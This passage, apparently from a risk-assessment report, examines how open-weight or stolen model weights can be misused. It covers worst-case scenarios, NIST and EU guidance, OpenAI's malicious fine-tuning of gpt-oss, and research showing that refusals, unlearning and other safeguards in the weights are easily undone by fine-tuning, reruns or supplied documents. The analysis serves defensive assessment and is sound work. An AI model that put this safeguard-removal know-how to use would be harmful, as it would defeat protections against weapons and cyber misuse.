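Even the stacked estimate is below the theoretical maximum, in which everything that could go wrong does. In the hospital example, all 200 groups would attack in the same year and succeed, causing $2 billion of harm instead of the expected $20 million. This is an upper bound only if there can't be more than 200 groups, each group attacks at most once, and no attack causes more than $10 million of harm. The limit of 200 groups is doubtful if anyone can copy the file.

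The UK government uses a less extreme standard when it plans for emergencies such as floods and pandemics. Its "reasonable worst case" is roughly the worst version of an event that planners consider plausible after excluding highly unlikely variations. For the hospitals, planners might settle on 30 attacks, of which 15 succeed and cause $150 million of harm. A health service could use that figure to decide how many spare systems and staff it needs, but it could hardly plan for every criminal group succeeding at once.

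The weakness of this approach is that "reasonable" is hard to judge. Flood planners can consult long records of rainfall and river levels to judge what is highly unlikely. No comparable record exists for the misuse of frontier models, and the models change every few months. An assessor may discard a scenario as implausible only because nobody has had the tools to attempt it before.

Tse and colleagues use "worst-case scenario" for their upper envelope, which is closer to a theoretical maximum but applies only to the model's capability. An assessor could combine the two approaches by testing for the most a capable holder could get from the weights, then using reasonable worst-case values for how many people would try and how much damage they would do. The assessor should then state which approach produced each number, because readers might otherwise mistake the result for an upper bound on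 harm.

### What the US draft asks about theft and release

NIST AI 800-1 is voluntary guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which is part of the standards agency NIST. NIST published a second public draft, which deals with marginal risk, in January 2025 after more than 70 experts had commented on the first.

For theft, the institute recommends that developers estimate the risk of misuse if someone gets unauthorised access to the model. The estimate should consider the thieves' motives and skill, the threat from insiders, and the results of simulated break-ins. The definition of unauthorised access also covers information that would substantially help someone recreate the model, so a scenario can include stolen know-how as well as stolen weights.

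The institute's strongest recommendation concerns models that are safe only as long as they stay secret. It advises developers to build such a model only when they have sufficiently reduced the risk of theft, and to adjust or halt the work if they learn that the risk has risen. The institute doesn't define "sufficiently", so a company near SL3 could claim to meet the condition because it can keep most criminals out, and a critic could disagree because a state could still get in.

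To inform decisions about how to release a model, the institute wants test teams to consider every level of access, from a restricted service to the weights, and find the lowest level at which they can cause the harm. If a team succeeds only with the weights, a hosted service may be acceptable where an open release would not be. When the testers have less time or expertise than a real attacker, the developer should compensate, for example by giving them more access or splitting the task into easier parts. The institute also suggests a margin of safety that is larger for more severe or less certain risks.

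The institute admits that developers may be unable to imitate a real attacker's resources, and that a fully realistic attempt could be dangerous or unethical. It also says that success in a test that uses fewer resources may not carry over to realistic conditions.

### What the EU code asks

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is also voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help companies comply with a law, the EU's AI Act. Developers may show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission is due to begin enforcing them a year later.

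Developers who sign the code's safety chapter commit to writing scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. Systemic risks are risks from the most capable models that could affect society on a large scale. Developers must always include four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. They must also estimate the probability and severity of the harm, in words or numbers. The number of scenarios and their level of detail need only be "appropriate", and the code doesn't specifically require a worst case.

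Developers must include a safety margin to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that someone gets round. All three are especially relevant to copies outside the developer's control. But a developer that has already set every factor in its scenario at a pessimistic value should say so when it reports the margin, or the European Commission could count the same caution twice.

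Signatories must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the misusers in their scenario, so a developer whose scenarios include only ordinary users could meet this requirement with weaker tests. That would be hard to defend for an open-weight release, since professional teams and states can download the weights too.

The code treats a model's vulnerability to theft, its vulnerability to safeguard removal, and how its developer distributes it as possible sources of risk. Each developer must name the attackers its security should withstand, including insiders and an outside group much like RAND's OC3, the class that includes crime syndicates. Developers need to include states only if they count them among the "other expected threat actors", so a company could meet the minimum without writing a scenario in which a state steals its model.

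The code exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public. This exemption makes sense in terms of marginal risk, but less so for a model that is weaker overall yet unusually good at one dangerous task. The code doesn't specify how to compare such a model with a public one.

For all other models, the commitment to protect the weights lasts until the developer publishes or securely deletes them. If the developer later finds the risks unacceptable, the code's remedies include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, but none of these works on a copy outside the developer's control.

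## How do assessors measure the most a hostile user could get from the weights?

A model's capability ceiling is the most that a given type of holder could get it to do after modifying it. To estimate this ceiling, assessors do malicious fine-tuning themselves and test the result. OpenAI introduced this kind of test in August 2025, when it released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

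### Why a test of the released model can mislead

One of OpenAI's tests consists of long written questions about biological threats. Human experts score about 20% on it. As released, gpt-oss-120b scored about 0% because it refused to answer, so this score didn't measure how much it knew. After OpenAI trained the model to comply and gave it extra biology training, it scored higher than the experts.

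In OpenAI's study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that developers of earlier open models had estimated harm from how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. A hostile user has no reason to leave that version unchanged.

Partial refusals are harder to notice. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) includes hacking exercises in which gpt-oss-120b sometimes outlined a strategy in general terms without carrying it out. Meta thought this might partly explain why the model solved none of the hard exercises. But a model that lacked the skill could give the same vague answer, so assessors can't distinguish refusal from inability by the score alone.

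An assessor can also get a low score by giving the model inadequate tools, for example by leaving out a web browser when the task needs one. For biology, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends that before releasing a model, developers test how it performs after adversarial fine-tuning.

### The attacker OpenAI imagined

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The attacker could train the model much further but couldn't build one as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This limit makes sense for a model that anyone can download, because someone who could build an equivalent would gain less from the download. It would make less sense for a stolen frontier model, since the thief might be a state with its own AI developers.

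Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that assessors should write down such assumptions before they test, much as medical researchers register the plan of a trial. He proposes six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI's description covers skill, infrastructure and money fairly well, but doesn't specify how large the attacker's organisation is or how long it would keep trying. Time matters a great deal because anyone who has downloaded the weights can return to them years later.

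The fine-tuning aimed to stop the model from refusing and to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. OpenAI left out a third danger it tracks, AI's ability to speed up AI research, because gpt-oss was far from a worrying level and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

The team relied mainly on reinforcement learning for both aims. In this method, a model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful answers more likely. They used OpenAI's most effective internal methods, which few attackers could match. OpenAI kept the modified weights private and published only an outline of the training procedure.

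The question was whether the result would reach the level OpenAI calls "High". In biology, a model at this level can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, that enables them to create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below High, but was treating the newer ChatGPT Agent as High in biology.

### What the biology tests found

The training reduced refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. OpenAI then compared the biology version with o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It used a version of o3 without refusals to simulate an attacker who had bypassed them.

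The table combines the study with the model card, OpenAI's document describing gpt-oss and its safety tests. A "strong expert" is at the 80th percentile of the scientists who took the test.

| Test | What the model has to do | Experts' score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Write detailed answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
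| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about know-how that scientists rarely write down | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Work out what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure | 42% for the median expert | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Do the same for procedures that aren't online | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below |

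The modified model answered written questions well but was worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. That weakness could matter more than its strengths, because someone without laboratory experience would repeatedly need help with troubleshooting.

Wallace and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other tests. In the model card's results, o3 is ahead on all of them, including tacit knowledge. The study's results come from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and the card's from the released one, and a one-point difference could easily be noise.

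SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 came out too late for these tests, but OpenAI included them in its own. On most of OpenAI's tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss without the extra training. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability publicly available, without significantly advancing the frontier.

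Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing. OpenAI also tried having the model answer each question many times and taking the most common answer. This didn't help on the tacit-knowledge test, the only test for which OpenAI reported results with this method.

### Hacking tests and the 367 attempts

OpenAI gave the hacking version two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model has to break into a deliberately flawed program and find a hidden piece of text. In cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, it has to chain several steps together, as a real intruder would. OpenAI had five ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty.

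Every model, including o3, scored 0% on the ranges without hints. The sources differ about the results with hints. Wallace and colleagues indicate that some attempts succeeded, while OpenAI wrote in the model card that no model solved any range even with hints. On professional-level challenges, the extra training improved performance too little to distinguish from chance, and gpt-oss remained about three percentage points below o3.

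Removing refusals couldn't help with these hacking tasks, because gpt-oss had never refused them. Browsing hardly helped either. Even after training with a browser, the model made no attempt to use it 74% of the time. Most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools, or giving up on a promising approach and guessing, and had little to do with knowledge of hacking.

An attacker with an uncontrolled copy can also simply try again. Wallace and colleagues therefore estimated how many attempts per challenge the model would need to solve 75% of the professional ones. They used this formula:

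**Share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)**

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α (alpha) describes how similar repeated attempts are. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is less than 1, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so each further attempt adds less. In a made-up example where p is 10%, reaching a 75% chance of at least one success takes 14 attempts if α is 1 and 174 if α is 0.5.

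For gpt-oss, the estimate was 367 attempts. Someone who holds the weights and can run ten instances at once could make them in 37 rounds. Wallace and colleagues thought that many attempts might be practical for a well-resourced attacker working in private, such as one searching publicly available code for flaws. So many attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system, where hundreds of failures could set off alarms.

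The estimate of 367 attempts is only a rough guide. In the model card, OpenAI describes 16 attempts per challenge, and if the curve is based on those, 367 is far outside the data. The formula also assumes that the share solved approaches 100% as attempts increase. If the model can't solve some challenges at all, reaching 75% could take many more attempts or be impossible.

### What outside reviewers could and could not check

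OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted. METR's tally adds up to eight, with five of the urgent ones implemented and one partly addressed.

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA. The earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so that test seemed especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High. An early version of the test had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models. OpenAI also added training material closer to the test, published refusal rates before and after the fine-tuning, and stated its assumptions about the attacker.

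OpenAI only partly followed one recommendation, to publish clear criteria for High. It had not said which expert baselines a model would have to exceed, and described the decision as a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It didn't reveal the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

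As a result, outside readers can't tell how close the modified model came to High, though they can see that it beat experts on one kind of question and fell short on another. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model hadn't reached High. A commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point similarly criticizes AI developers in general for measuring safety privately against standards they set themselves.

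METR's review was also narrow by design. METR could recommend only steps OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and it didn't judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the published review. METR kept its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a passage about the criteria for High that compared the draft study with the published one.

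OpenAI acted on 11 of the three reviewers' 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 urgent ones. One urgent suggestion it declined was to let the model generate several attempts and select the best in every test. OpenAI had tried something like this in part of the study and expected little gain from repeating everything. That was a sensible way to save effort, but OpenAI can't claim to have tried every method its reviewers thought important.

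### Does such a test give an upper bound?

The capability ceiling is the best result that someone holding the weights could get with any method available to them. A fine-tuning test shows what one team achieved with the methods it tried, so the team's best result, if measured accurately, is a lower bound on the ceiling. It is an upper bound only for holders who could do no better than the testers did.

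In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI is inconsistent about whether its tests show the most the model can do. It describes the biology tests as designed to test the model's "upper-bound capabilities", but says its results on hacking challenges "likely represent lower bounds" because better software around the model or better ways of drawing out its abilities could raise the scores. The biology results are also lower bounds.

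Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a determined attacker might do better. Their training sets were small and left out whole skills. For example, the hacking set had plenty of cryptography but no real, previously unknown software flaws. Their tools were also basic. Other researchers had already improved results by having one model divide the work among several others, and an attacker might use specialist hacking software or combine gpt-oss with other models.

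An attacker might also add knowledge by training gpt-oss more extensively on documents, including the kind of hazardous material that OpenAI filtered out of its original training data. The study has some evidence that this wouldn't help much. OpenAI's o4-mini had trained on about twice as much biology-related data, yet did no better on the biology tests than its general ability would suggest. But comparing two different models is indirect, and an experiment that restored the missing documents to gpt-oss would be more convincing.

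Casper and colleagues add that fine-tuning is only one way to alter a model. Someone who holds the weights can also edit them directly or merge two models, and researchers have studied these methods as attacks much less than fine-tuning. Even fine-tuning has so many settings that testing every combination is impractical.

Methods that nobody has invented yet could also get more out of the weights. The hacking version of gpt-oss failed largely because it used its time poorly and stopped too early. Better software around the model might correct some of these problems without changing the weights, so the hacking result could become outdated sooner than the biology one.

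Zero scores are also weaker evidence than they appear. If a model fails all 30 of its independent attempts at a simulated break-in, its true chance of success on each attempt could still be as high as about 9.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A model with a 1% chance per attempt would fail all 30 about 74% of the time, but it would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 367 attempts. Extra attempts help less if the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

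Scores can also be too high. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that this may happen when the test resembles the model's training data. OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions to its hacking challenges, and built TroubleshootingBench from procedures that weren't online. Most of the biology tests are harmless stand-ins for steps in a dangerous project, and a high score on one doesn't show that a novice could carry out the real step. An assessor therefore can't treat a score as an exact lower bound on real danger either.

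Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That is true if "safe" means safe no matter who holds the weights. But an assessor can still learn something from a failed attempt to make a model dangerous, especially if the attempt was expensive and the model remained far below the threshold. OpenAI's test is good evidence about attackers with a million dollars and ordinary methods, but much weaker evidence about a state that spends a hundred times as much or anyone using the methods of 2028.

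Developers of closed models face this difficulty too. According to Zhang, in February 2026 Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that it might soon be impossible to clearly rule out the next threshold. A developer that can't rule out a dangerous capability in a model it monitors has even less basis for ruling it out once others can retrain that model.

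### The start-up outside the threat model

METR mentions one case that it was not asked to consider. A biology start-up with more resources than OpenAI's imagined attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively for its own work and then publish the new weights, without anyone at the company intending harm. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that training for ordinary science can produce dangerous abilities as a by-product.

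A malicious user could then start from the company's model. The company would already have paid for the most expensive work, which is collecting specialist data and making the model better at biology, and the user might only need to remove any remaining refusals. The budget that OpenAI assumed for an attacker would no longer limit what the user could get.

This is a serious gap because companies retrain open models all the time, and the freedom to do so is one of the main reasons to publish weights. Unlike many criminals, a start-up can also hire biologists openly, buy data and test the model's advice in its own laboratory.

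A well-funded, lawful company might improve the model and publish the result, though it might instead keep such a valuable model to itself, or test it carefully before publishing it. An assessor could run a second scenario in which a company does publish an improved version. This would be hard to simulate in the few weeks before a release, but the assessor could at least say that the estimated ceiling applies only until somebody publishes a stronger version, and could repeat the test when that happens.

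### Why OpenAI thought its comparison was cautious

OpenAI was more confident about how gpt-oss compared with other open models than about the most gpt-oss could do. OpenAI had fine-tuned gpt-oss to bring out its dangerous abilities but hadn't done the same to DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3, so most of the differences in set-up favoured gpt-oss. If another model matched gpt-oss anyway, that model was probably at least as capable.

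In a made-up example, gpt-oss scores 50 after fine-tuning and a rival scores 48 without it. If fine-tuning would raise the rival to 53, gpt-oss leads only because of unequal effort, and it adds less risk than the test suggests.

This argument makes it less likely that OpenAI underestimated how far gpt-oss was ahead of its rivals, but it doesn't show how dangerous any of these models could become. If better tools would add 20 points to every model's score, the gaps between them would stay the same, but the absolute danger would be much greater. Wallace and colleagues also note that scores leave out differences such as how easy a model is to fine-tune or how often it hallucinates. A model that is no stronger than its rivals but much easier to modify could still add risk.

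The comparison also depended on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with the open model DeepSeek R1-0528, but Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the tests. OpenAI reported that, with these newer models available, gpt-oss no longer significantly advanced the state of the art on its biosecurity tests. The baseline had changed within a few weeks, even though the gpt-oss weights were no more or less dangerous than before.

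On OpenAI's website, the abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* says that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". The abstract of the version for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, says instead that the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss "is limited". The ICLR claim needs more support because it is about the effects of the release rather than what OpenAI did. The tests support it for the models and attackers of mid-2025.

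### How far models have moved since

In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the best models were still well below expert hackers and struggled to complete complex operations. By April 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* cites this report as a reason not to publish weights indiscriminately. Mythos Preview is a closed model, but open models have trailed closed ones by an estimated six months to a year.

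Open models have also improved at the general skills that gpt-oss lacked. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that GLM 5.2, an open model from Z.AI, scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 89.5% for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark tests how well models carry out tasks through a computer's command line. It doesn't measure hacking, but if poor handling of tools and time held gpt-oss back, a model that handles them well could do much more with the same knowledge of hacking.

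Cyber ranges also provide some direct evidence. Forkast, a trade news site, reported on an assessment of Kimi K3 in which GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of a simulated attack on average and US models reached step 28.5. These results are preliminary, have wide margins of error, and come from a different simulation, so they can't be compared directly with the zeros of 2025. Still, a developer can no longer assume that an open model will fail such a test because gpt-oss did.

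The assessment also found that K3 helped to develop attacks "without pushback". If a model already complies, training away its refusals will add little for those tasks, so a test of the released version comes closer to showing what someone with the weights could get. The assessor would still have to find out whether further training or better tools could make K3 more capable.

### Tests on the open models of 2026

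Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They checked the documentation of widely used models, including the most downloaded 2025 language model from each of ten organisations. Only OpenAI mentioned such tests. Developers may run tests they don't report.

At least one developer has since reported comparable tests. Before publishing the weights of Inkling and Inkling-Small in July 2026, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both to comply with harmful requests and tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It found no assistance beyond what existing open models could provide. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling, including FAR.AI, which tried to draw out dangerous abilities in the same subjects.

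Whether this contradicts Casper and colleagues depends partly on what counts as a frontier model, since Thinking Machines says its models are not the most capable. The test also appears to cover only half of OpenAI's method, because Thinking Machines describes training the models to comply but not training them to be better at biology or hacking. It gives no scores for the modified versions.

The missing half may matter less than it seems. In OpenAI's biology tests, removing refusals and adding a browser accounted for most of the gain, and extra hacking training added almost nothing. But gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. A model with less of that training might have more to gain, and only testing Inkling could show whether it does.

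Outsiders could repeat the experiment because the weights are public, but it would be expensive. Inkling has 975 billion weights, and even its compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of processor memory to run. Without published scores, most readers have to take the company's conclusion on trust.

Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its assessment of Code World Model, a much smaller open programming model with 32 billion weights. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, and said it intended to explore fine-tuning in future assessments. The assumption is a poor reason to skip the test, because a non-expert can download a version that an expert has modified.

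The omission may not have changed the answer in this case. Meta found Code World Model comparable to or weaker than three existing open models, and none of the four fully broke into any of ten practice machines. But Meta tested all four as released, so the results don't show how they would compare after someone had tried to make them dangerous. For a stronger model, missing that information could have serious consequences.

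These differences make results hard to compare across companies. Özcan and colleagues found large disparities in safety practice among developers and no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release advanced models openly. A developer can report that it tested a "worst case" whether it spent an afternoon removing refusals or a million dollars on further training. To make the phrase informative, the developer would have to publish at least the assumed attacker, the amount of effort, the tools, the scores and the level at which it would have withheld the weights.

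## How much can safeguards inside the weights be relied on?

OpenAI removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals with its most effective internal training methods, but most people who hold a model's weights have nothing comparable. A scenario therefore needs an assumption about how well refusals and any other safeguards in the weights withstand people with more ordinary means. Researchers use the term "tamper resistance" for how well such safeguards survive deliberate modification.

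Safeguards inside the weights have held up badly so far. A small amount of further training can undo a model's refusals. Developers have also tried "unlearning", which means training a finished model to lose dangerous knowledge. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. Tse and colleagues cite research in which ten examples on unrelated subjects were enough, which suggests that unlearning had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. According to their summary, the 2026 International AI Safety Report describes work on more durable safeguards as promising but hard to make robust.

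*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks, with 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model scored above 0.74 after the attack that worked best on it, including five versions of a Llama model that other researchers had hardened. The score isn't a probability of harm, and a convincing answer can still be wrong, but a cautious assessor could not count on any of these models' refusals.

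### The safety gap

The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimated it for two families of open models, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5. They knew of no benchmark that pairs realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. So they multiplied two simpler measures:

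**Effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests the model complies with × accuracy on harmless questions about related science**

Removing the safeguards greatly increased compliance but hardly changed accuracy. On biology, the original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, and the stripped versions with up to 95%. Accuracy depended on model size, rising from about 55% with 1 billion weights to about 85% with 405 billion. If both models went from 5% compliance to 95%, the gap would be about 0.50 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger.

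Both models would score below 0.05 with safeguards in place, so an assessor who tested only the released versions would rate them about equally safe, even though the larger one contains much more knowledge. The gap also grew with size in the Qwen models.

The evidence covers only two families, and Dombrowski and colleagues warn that the estimate is too high if models do worse on dangerous questions than on harmless ones. The scale is also narrow, since guessing among four options scores about 25% and a model at 85% has little room to improve. A harder test would be needed to show whether the gap keeps growing in the stronger models of 2026.

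Still, refusals lower only the first factor in the formula, and whoever holds the weights can raise it again. To lower the second, the developer has to keep the knowledge out of the weights.

### Never teaching the model

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Safety training comes later and mostly changes how the model responds, so the knowledge remains and someone who holds the weights can bring it back into use. If the developer leaves the relevant documents out of pretraining, the holder has to teach the model the subject from scratch.

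In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by training several models that differed mainly in which documents a filter had removed. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text. The stricter filter removed every document containing two or more keywords from a list about dangerous biology, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A looser version passed the flagged documents from the final stage to a small classifier, which restored about half of them. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

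The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions about harmless biology that stands in for dangerous knowledge. Guessing works well on these questions, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right. So the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version of the test that didn't show the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version, and they showed no apparent loss of general ability.

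The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on scientific text about the missing subjects for up to 10,000 weight updates, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text, not chosen for its biology content, quickly undid the best of those later safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

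This is the best evidence for any safeguard in the weights, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, and expect good training text to be harder to get. The documents and questions they used had cost over $200,000 to create. That might stop a lone amateur, but it is well within the seven-figure computing budget that OpenAI assumed for its attacker, and a state could use its own biologists to produce the text.

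If the removed documents were of average length, the strict filter took out roughly 42 billion tokens in the main stage, and the attack put back less than 1% as much. An attacker wouldn't need all of the removed text, since most of it was probably harmless, but the experiment doesn't show what a much larger attack would restore.

### Handing the model what it doesn't know

Someone using a filtered model can also give it the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary, because filtering had limited their stored knowledge but they could still use information in the prompt.

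The team found that circuit breaking, a kind of later training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, was a partial remedy. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking resisted answering even when the text they were given contained the answer. But every defence failed when the team both trained the models further and supplied them with documents. Teaching the models false biology had no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores.

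O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person can find the same information a search tool can, so the model may add little. That is partly right, but a novice may be able to find a paper without being able to follow it, and a model that explains the paper would be a real help. Someone would still have to test whether a filtered model can make a difficult paper usable for a beginner, because the team designed the experiment's questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the summary.

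A scenario should therefore give the model a web browser and a folder of documents by default. Filtering still helps where the information is hard to find or nobody has written it down.

### Why halving the data did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI's experience looks much less encouraging. Roughly halving some of gpt-oss's biology data didn't substantially change its scores relative to o4-mini's, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that the filtering hadn't produced easy gains.

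The difference most likely arises because halving a large amount of data still leaves a lot. If 1,000 documents explain some fact, removing half leaves 500, which may be plenty for a model to learn it, while a filter that catches 99% leaves ten. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much so that they would miss as little as possible.

The comparison by O'Brien and colleagues was also better controlled, because they trained matching models with and without the filter. Other differences between gpt-oss and o4-mini could have hidden a modest effect. O'Brien and colleagues also mainly tested recall of facts, whereas several of OpenAI's tests required troubleshooting, which depends more on general reasoning.

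Model size is another possible explanation. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models that learn more from each document need more extensive filtering. If they do, filtering could work less well on a frontier model than it did on the model with 6.9 billion weights. Casper and colleagues also complain that developers seldom publish how much data they filtered, which makes such comparisons difficult.

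OpenAI's result also says little about what an attacker could gain by restoring the hazardous documents, which OpenAI removed with a separate filter.

### Which dangers filtering can reach

Filtering training data seems to work for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents. It works less well for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text or complying with harmful requests, which a model can pick up almost anywhere in the data. Tse and colleagues' claim that filtered models resist tampering far better holds for only some kinds of filtering. One of the three studies they cite concerns a model trained on text filtered for harmful content in general. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked versions of that model, those versions were not consistently harder to tamper with than unfiltered ones.

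Hacking is a difficult case for filtering because the programming skill that makes a model useful to a software company also makes it useful to an intruder. Removing that skill would leave the developer with little to sell. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. Until someone answers it, an assessor has much less reason to rely on filtering in a cyber scenario than in a biological one.

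Tse and colleagues also describe a method from July 2026 that separates selected capabilities into modules during pretraining, so the developer can withhold a module when it publishes the rest. Researchers have shown this only at small scale. It would be more useful for open release than for protecting against theft, since an intruder might take the withheld module too.

The favourable reviews of filtering are less independent than they look, because Stephen Casper co-led the *Deep Ignorance* study, is the first author of the 2026 review of open problems, and belonged to the writing group for the international report's 2025 update. This overlap is no reason to doubt the results. But the models are public, so an unconnected team could start attacking them now, and that would add more evidence than another favourable summary.

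### How a durability test can mislead

Earlier claims of tamper resistance have failed when other people checked them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presented TAR as the first method to withstand rigorous attack, and reported that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning across 28 attacks. RepNoise's developers reported that a model with their defence still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples.

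Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the tests on the two teams' published models. They used only the kinds of attack that each team had said its defence could stop. Small changes in the set-up, such as different software for the same training or a slightly different question format, could make the defences much less effective. Just rerunning an attack with different random choices could break either defence.

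An attacker can rerun an attack until it works, so the developer should report the worst result from many runs. An average can look reassuring even when the attack succeeds in some runs.

A review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but that even the best defences resisted only several hundred when attacked independently. O'Brien and colleagues' figure of 10,000 steps also comes from tests of their own defences, although they attacked their models for longer than any comparable study that they knew of.

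A test can also measure the wrong thing. Qi and colleagues found that scores on the usual weapons-knowledge questions were sometimes unrelated to whether a model had lost the knowledge. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, adds that a holder may not need to change the weights, because manipulating the prompts or the model's internal activity can take far fewer resources. *TamperTest*, a tool also from 2026, monitors a model throughout fine-tuning. This could reveal that a safeguard failed early in a run, even when the final model is too damaged to be useful.

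Qi and colleagues compare a good durability claim to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating means that the safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that it is impossible to open.

### What a cautious scenario should assume

A worst-case scenario should not count refusals, or the developer's attempts to suppress knowledge after pretraining, as protection. Refusals do deter casual users, and an estimate of typical misuse could reasonably include that effect, but a casual user can also download a version whose safeguards someone else has removed.

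A model's lack of knowledge can be relied on as a safeguard only if someone has made a determined attempt to restore that knowledge, using further training and supplied documents together, and has failed. Even then, it should be relied on only against holders who could do no more than those testers did. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* would justify some reliance against a holder who has a modest collection of text for further training but no documents to give the model while using it, and none against a holder who has both.

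## How do controls on dual-use goods put an upper limit on harm?

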